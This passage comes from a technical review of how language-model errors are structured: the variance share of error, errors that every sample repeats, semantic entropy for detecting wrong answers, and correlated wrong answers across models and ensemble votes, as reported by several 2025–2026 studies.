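| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean turns even a narrow lead into near certainty, so votes of 4, 3 and 2 score 0.997. Squared error avoids that jump, but it also gives a high share to the model that is right eight times out of nine. Any measure of this kind would, because the rare wrong answer differs from the model's usual answer. The share describes the composition of the error, not how often errors occur.

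Graham and colleagues also show that, over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence with one-letter answers is roughly

(answers that depart from the model's most common answer) / (wrong answers).

A question that the model always gets wrong in the same way adds only to the denominator. If a larger model reliably answers such questions correctly, the ratio rises, even if its answers have also become more consistent. The following example compares two models on 100 questions, each of which they answer correctly unless stated otherwise.

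| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 30 | 5 |
| Questions answered wrongly in 20% of samples | 20 | 15 |
| Error rate | 34% | 8% |
| Answers that depart from the most common one | 4% | 3% |
| Error-incoherence | 12% | 38% |

The larger model makes fewer errors and departs from its usual answer less often, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

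On the hardest fifth of MMLU, Graham and colleagues compared the real models' error-incoherence with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples differ, how often a sample differs from the most common answer, and how often the model errs on questions it usually gets right. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA.

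### Which findings the objection reaches

The objection applies directly to the trend with size in the open-weight models, where larger models' repeated answers didn't disagree more often. Variance may still make up a larger share of the remaining error on the hardest questions, since that share can rise while variance and total error both fall. The share is the relevant quantity for estimating how much of a model's error resampling could expose, but it is a poor measure of how erratic the model is. Cross-entropy on single letters also exaggerates the share.

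The trend with reasoning length is harder to explain by the artefact Graham and colleagues identified, and they did not re-measure that trend. The artefact makes error-incoherence rise as accuracy improves, but accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer and hardly changed in the comparison within questions. The Qwen3 results on length use the same one-letter format, so their exact levels are doubtful, but aggregation probably doesn't explain the direction of the trend.

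For the multiple-choice questions in their main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues asked the models to give a probability for each option, so the calculation with single letters doesn't apply to those answers. The SWE-bench calculation doesn't use a geometric mean, but a test's variance share equals its pass rate, so a test that usually passes still gets a high share.

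The objection also doesn't affect their experiment on combining samples. They sampled 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as the theory requires for independent samples.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that remain after averaging. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and drew 15 random samples. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They treated two answers as equivalent if a language-inference model classified each as implying the other.

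The tests covered nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

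Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Suppose a one-token answer is wrong with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between them, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94. The chance that 15 samples all give that wrong answer rises from about 4% to 40%.

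Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore produce differing answers for some of the self-consistent errors, but also for more of the questions the model gets right. If larger models also put more probability on their top answer, some inconsistent errors would become self-consistent without any new mistakes, which could explain part of the trend with size.

### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers can differ in wording but have the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, therefore groups the samples by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. A high value suggests an error. In the simplest form, the probability of a group is its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean 1941 and three mean 1942, the semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. If all ten mean 1942, it is zero, however they are phrased.

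Tan and colleagues tested how well this and other methods distinguish wrong answers from right ones, using separate test sets for the two kinds of error. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
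| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's states | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across four models and both data sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost entirely from how self-consistent errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because 15 samples agreed, so another ten samples will usually agree too. If the entropy were zero for every error in the set, the score couldn't exceed 0.5, and it would fall below 0.5 if the samples for some right answers varied at all. A user who sorted answers by semantic entropy would then check those right answers before any of the errors.

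The other rows are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't prevent the model's probabilities or internal states from signalling one. Both helped detect these errors, though less well than they detected inconsistent ones. The classifiers needed labelled answers for training. When the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on TriviaQA instead of SciQ, its score on self-consistent SciQ errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

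### Two claims about scale

If inconsistent errors fall with model size and self-consistent ones don't, the variance share of the error should fall too. Hägele and colleagues found this on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share rose in two of three model families. Most SciQ and TriviaQA questions have short factual answers, so they may be closer to the easy questions, but neither study tested that.

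The two studies also count errors differently. If a model's greedy answer and eight of its nine samples are correct, Tan and colleagues record no error, while error-incoherence counts the ninth sample entirely as variance. If fourteen of fifteen samples repeat the same wrong answer, Tan and colleagues call the error inconsistent, while error-incoherence counts it mostly as bias. The results can therefore differ without contradicting each other. Both the counts of inconsistent errors and the re-measurement by Graham and colleagues suggest that larger models contradict themselves less often.

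Tan and colleagues used models from 2024, and Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, so all these models are old by now. Graham and colleagues also sampled 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the 2026 models Opus 5 and Fable 5, 20 times on each of 175 questions. A language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The average entropy was 0.06, the same as if one of the 20 answers dissented on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

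They chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, so other questions may well produce more disagreement. They also measured agreement, not accuracy. But when a model almost never contradicts itself, resampling can expose very few of its errors, however many it makes.

A different model may not repeat those errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure excludes questions on which the Llama model gave the same wrong answer in only some of its samples. The Llama model was also five times as large, so it may just have answered more of the questions correctly.

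## Answers from different language models

A mixed ensemble can expose errors that resampling one model can't, because differences between the models' biases add to their disagreement. Zerhoudi had the six models answer survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of the 12 countries, then compared the proportion choosing each option with the proportion in real surveys.

### How much error six models shared

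Zerhoudi writes each model's error as the sum of three parts:

- a part that is the same for all models and all countries, about 37% of the error variance;
- a part that is the same for all models but differs between countries, about 21%;
- a part specific to the model, about 42%.

The error common to all models therefore makes up 58% of the variance, with a 95% interval of 53% to 65%.

These percentages correspond closely to the terms of the ambiguity identity. The common part is the error of the models' mean, and the average square of the model-specific part is their ambiguity. So if "error variance" means the average squared error, 42% of the error shows up as disagreement among the models.

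However, a variance normally measures squared distances from a mean, and subtracting an overall mean error would remove only common error. The visible share of the total squared error would then be somewhat below 42%. The difference is probably small, because the proportions choosing each option add up to 100% in both the survey and a model's answers. A model's errors on one question therefore add up to zero if the analysis includes every option.

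The small number of models matters more. If six models had no bias and independent errors of equal size, a sixth of their error would remain in the mean and count as shared. Allowing for this, 58% shared error among six models corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.50 between two models' errors. With an unlimited number of similar models, about 50% of the error would appear as disagreement, compared with 42% for these six. Some of that disagreement comes from the limited number of answers drawn from each model, not from lasting differences between models.

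### Why disagreement ranked the survey errors

Zerhoudi classified an estimate as invalid if its error clearly exceeded ten percentage points. The models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 71% of the time. For estimated differences between two countries, the figure was 87%.

Part of the reason is that subtracting one country's estimate from the other's cancels any bias the two estimates share. Suppose surveys find that 45% of people in one country and 35% in another agree with a statement, and the models' mean estimates are 60% and 50%. Both estimates are 15 points too high, but the estimated difference of 10 points is exactly right. Subtracting removes the 15-point error, which is in the models' mean and so doesn't show up as disagreement among them.

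Without the constant shared part, the model-specific part is at most 42/(42 + 21), or about two thirds, of what remains. This share is smaller if individual models also have constant biases, because those cancel too. For a related quantity, the difference between countries in the average answer on an ordered scale, 58% of the error variance was still common to all the models.

Disagreement ranked the errors in single proportions to some extent, which cancellation doesn't explain. A likely reason is that disagreement partly reflected how popular an option was. If hardly anyone chooses an option and all the models estimate a proportion near zero, both their disagreement and their error are small. Both can be larger for more popular options.

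One of Zerhoudi's checks supports this explanation. When the analysis kept only the option the models chose most often for each question, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.61 for differences between countries and from 0.71 to 0.35 for single proportions. A score below 0.5 means the models tended to disagree less on invalid estimates than on valid ones. This could happen if all six models assigned nearly everyone to the same answer, since real populations are seldom so uniform.

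The ranking also scored somewhat higher because the definition of an invalid estimate includes the uncertainty from the limited number of model answers, which is related to disagreement. When Zerhoudi used only the uncertainty in the human surveys, the scores fell to 0.63 for single proportions and 0.78 for differences.

Even a good ranking by disagreement can leave many errors in place. Before any checking, 63.7% of the differences that Zerhoudi could classify were invalid. If human researchers had checked the 20% with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining differences would still have been invalid.

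### Subtracting a bias learned from other countries

Human survey data can reduce the shared error much more directly. Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error for each question and option in seven countries, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The mean absolute error in those five countries fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Subtracting corrections that belonged to other questions raised the error to 24.6 points, so the gain depended on matching each correction to its question.

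The correction shifts all six models' estimates for an option by the same amount, so their disagreement doesn't change. The score for using disagreement to find invalid estimates also hardly changed, going from 0.72 to 0.71. If the squared error fell along with the absolute error, the share of it that shows up as disagreement must have risen.

The correction worked best where the bias varied least between countries. It reduced the error by 0.123 in the third of questions with the most constant bias, but by only 0.019 in the third where the bias varied most. The correction could make the estimates worse for a country where people answer very differently from those in the first seven countries. This would not show up in the models' disagreement, which stays the same.

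### Error correlations and the noise they contain

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities from general knowledge. Errors in single answers had a correlation of 0.591 between different models and 0.906 between repeated answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.591, averaging 30 models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones would.

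If these correlations are read as shares of error, at most about 41% of the error could show up as disagreement among different models, but only 9% among repeated answers from one model. The true shares are probably lower, because the correlations leave out a trend in error with the size of the quantity, which all the models shared. In six of the models, up to 11% of the error variance also came from differences between runs, because some runs used different versions of the prompt. Answers from the same run share this variance.

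As in the parcel example, noise in the target raises error correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that asking all three is only marginally more informative than asking one. But when error is measured as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the event's randomness enters every model's error. If two models forecast 45% and 55% for each of many fair coin tosses, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though they misjudge the probability in opposite directions. Much of the 0.77 correlation may therefore come from randomness in the events.

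Human ratings cause the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same résumé-job pairs by hand. For two models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. If a human rated a résumé too low, both models would appear to have rated it too high.

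### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
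| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

On Helm, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance rate, and on HuggingFace every pair did. In one of the closest pairs, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

More accurate models agreed more often. According to the paper's regressions, the 60% on Helm rises to 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the figure for such a pair rises only from 40% to 45%.

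This could mean that models acquire the same misconceptions as they improve, but the selection of questions could produce a similar trend. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may come mostly from questions with one very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on two questions, and all good models give the same correct answer to both. Those two questions make up a tenth of the shared errors if two models are both marked wrong on 20 questions, but half if two better models are both marked wrong on only four. The paper acknowledges that its measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to correct or some questions being harder.

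Its chance rates also assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. In reality, models can prefer certain positions in the list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that two OpenAI models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after the options had been shuffled. Ding therefore kept each model's wrong answers but randomly reassigned them among the questions to see how often they would match by chance. The comparison used 46 questions from GPQA and paired GPT-4.1 with three Claude models:

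| Paired with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus could be chance (p = 0.07), and there are so few questions that one answer changes a percentage by about seven or eight points. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and Ding suspects that a minority of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. On one of the six, the answer key gives B and all four models answered D. Still, the models usually repeated these shared wrong answers when asked again, so resampling a model would rarely have revealed them.

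### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A third model can contradict two that are both wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models without internet access, from at least 11 developers. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

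A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The models' reported accuracies average 74.6%, so voting lowered the error rate from an average of about 25% for single models to about 16%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best model did better alone. But only four of the 15 did better than the vote, and identifying them required the answer key.

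At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. From the reported counts, one can work out how the vote's errors were distributed:

| | Questions | Wrong votes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model right | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Some right, some wrong | 205 | 43 | 21% |
| Every model wrong | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Total | 305 | 48 | 16% |

At least one model gave the right answer on 43 of the 48 questions that the vote got wrong, or about nine in ten. The share of individual models' errors that another model contradicted is even higher, at least 94%. The 15 models made about 1,164 errors altogether, and only 75 of them came from the five questions that every model got wrong.

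But models also dissented when the vote was right, as it was on 162 of the 205 mixed questions. A lawyer who checked every question with a dissent would check about two thirds of the questions and find 90% of the vote's errors, while checking the same number at random would find 67%. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but about four of every five checks would only confirm the vote.

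Disagreement also does not show which answer is right. On 27 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right. The vote must have been wrong on all 27, because the remaining models, at least 12 of them, had only three wrong options to choose from, so at least four chose the same one. These questions account for more than half of the vote's errors. A user would see a few models disagree with a larger group on these questions, just as when a few weak models get an easy question wrong.

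Manrique and colleagues tested only a vote with equal weights, so their claim that no unsupervised rule for combining the answers could recover the right ones goes further than their results. Some of the hardest questions were also flawed. Two were about a specific resolution that the models hadn't been given, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Answers to such questions show little about a model's knowledge of the law.

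### Which models fail together

An ensemble would expose more errors if one could choose models that fail on different questions, but knowing who developed each model helps only a little with that choice. In the regressions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight on HuggingFace. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

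In the Colombian test, models of similar accuracy gave the most similar answers, and these models often came from different developers. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the comparison included right answers, so accurate models will look similar even if they share no errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a predictor in the models' ordinary writing. They collected about 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how different the texts were with a file compressor. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

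(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes and y to 120. If they have nothing in common, the joined text takes about 220 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share many patterns, it might take only 150, which gives a distance of 0.42.

Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each text, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that the new distances predicted. They then tested whether the remaining distance predicted shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

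Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors, but the relationship was weak. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four. With only accuracy controlled for, the average was −0.148.

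Difference in meaning by itself had almost no relation to shared errors (−0.019). Without the adjustment for byte frequencies, the compression distance had a correlation of the opposite sign (+0.101), so the result depends on that adjustment. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether an ensemble selected by their measure would make fewer errors. A correlation of this size also leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

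### Why the percentages differ

The percentages of shared error in this literature can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators, chance rates and sets of models. Even for the same two models, the choice of denominator makes a large difference. Suppose each model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, both are wrong on ten of these, and on six they choose the same wrong option. These six questions are

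- 60% of those on which both models are wrong;
- 30% of one model's errors;
- 20% of those on which at least one model is wrong.

The second model gives a different answer on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, although the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The Helm results are similar. Together with the overall agreement rates, they imply that a second model disagrees with about two thirds of a typical model's errors. The 9.6% overlap between a Llama and a Qwen model in the previous section has a third denominator, which includes questions that the Llama model answered correctly.

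The chance rates also differ:

| Result | Percentage of what | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, Zerhoudi | Error variance of six models | 17% |
| 60%, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Helm | Questions that two models both get wrong | 33% |
| 42%, the same paper, HuggingFace | Questions that two models both get wrong | 13% |
| 67%, Ding, Haiku 4.5 | Questions that two models both get wrong | 31% |
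| 87%, Manrique and colleagues | Models that get a question wrong | Not reported |

The 17% is the one sixth of the error that would remain after averaging six independent models with no bias. Most of the gap between Helm's 60% and HuggingFace's 42% comes from the number of options. Subtracting the chance rate and dividing by the largest possible excess over chance gives 40% for Helm and 34% for HuggingFace.

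For the Colombian questions, the chance rate depends on how Manrique and colleagues calculated the 87%. They may have found the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option on each question, then averaged those shares. In that case, a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%, and a question that two models got wrong would average 67% if they chose at random. The chance rate would then be well above one third, and 87% would be less striking than it seems.

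Researchers also disagree about which matching answers to attribute to chance. When nearly every model picks the same wrong option, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* counts the matches as excess agreement. Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and include that in the chance rate. Their measure is therefore better suited to finding pairs that are unusually alike, but it leaves out some of the error that all models share. The measure still assumes that two models fail independently, so differences in difficulty between questions raise its value, just as they raised the rate of joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

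The results also depend on which models are included. The leaderboards include many older and closely related models, while the Colombian test combined recent models such as GPT-5.4 with much weaker ones. Weak models tend to dissent more, often from right answers, so knowing that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions is little help in estimating how often three strong models would all be wrong on the same question.
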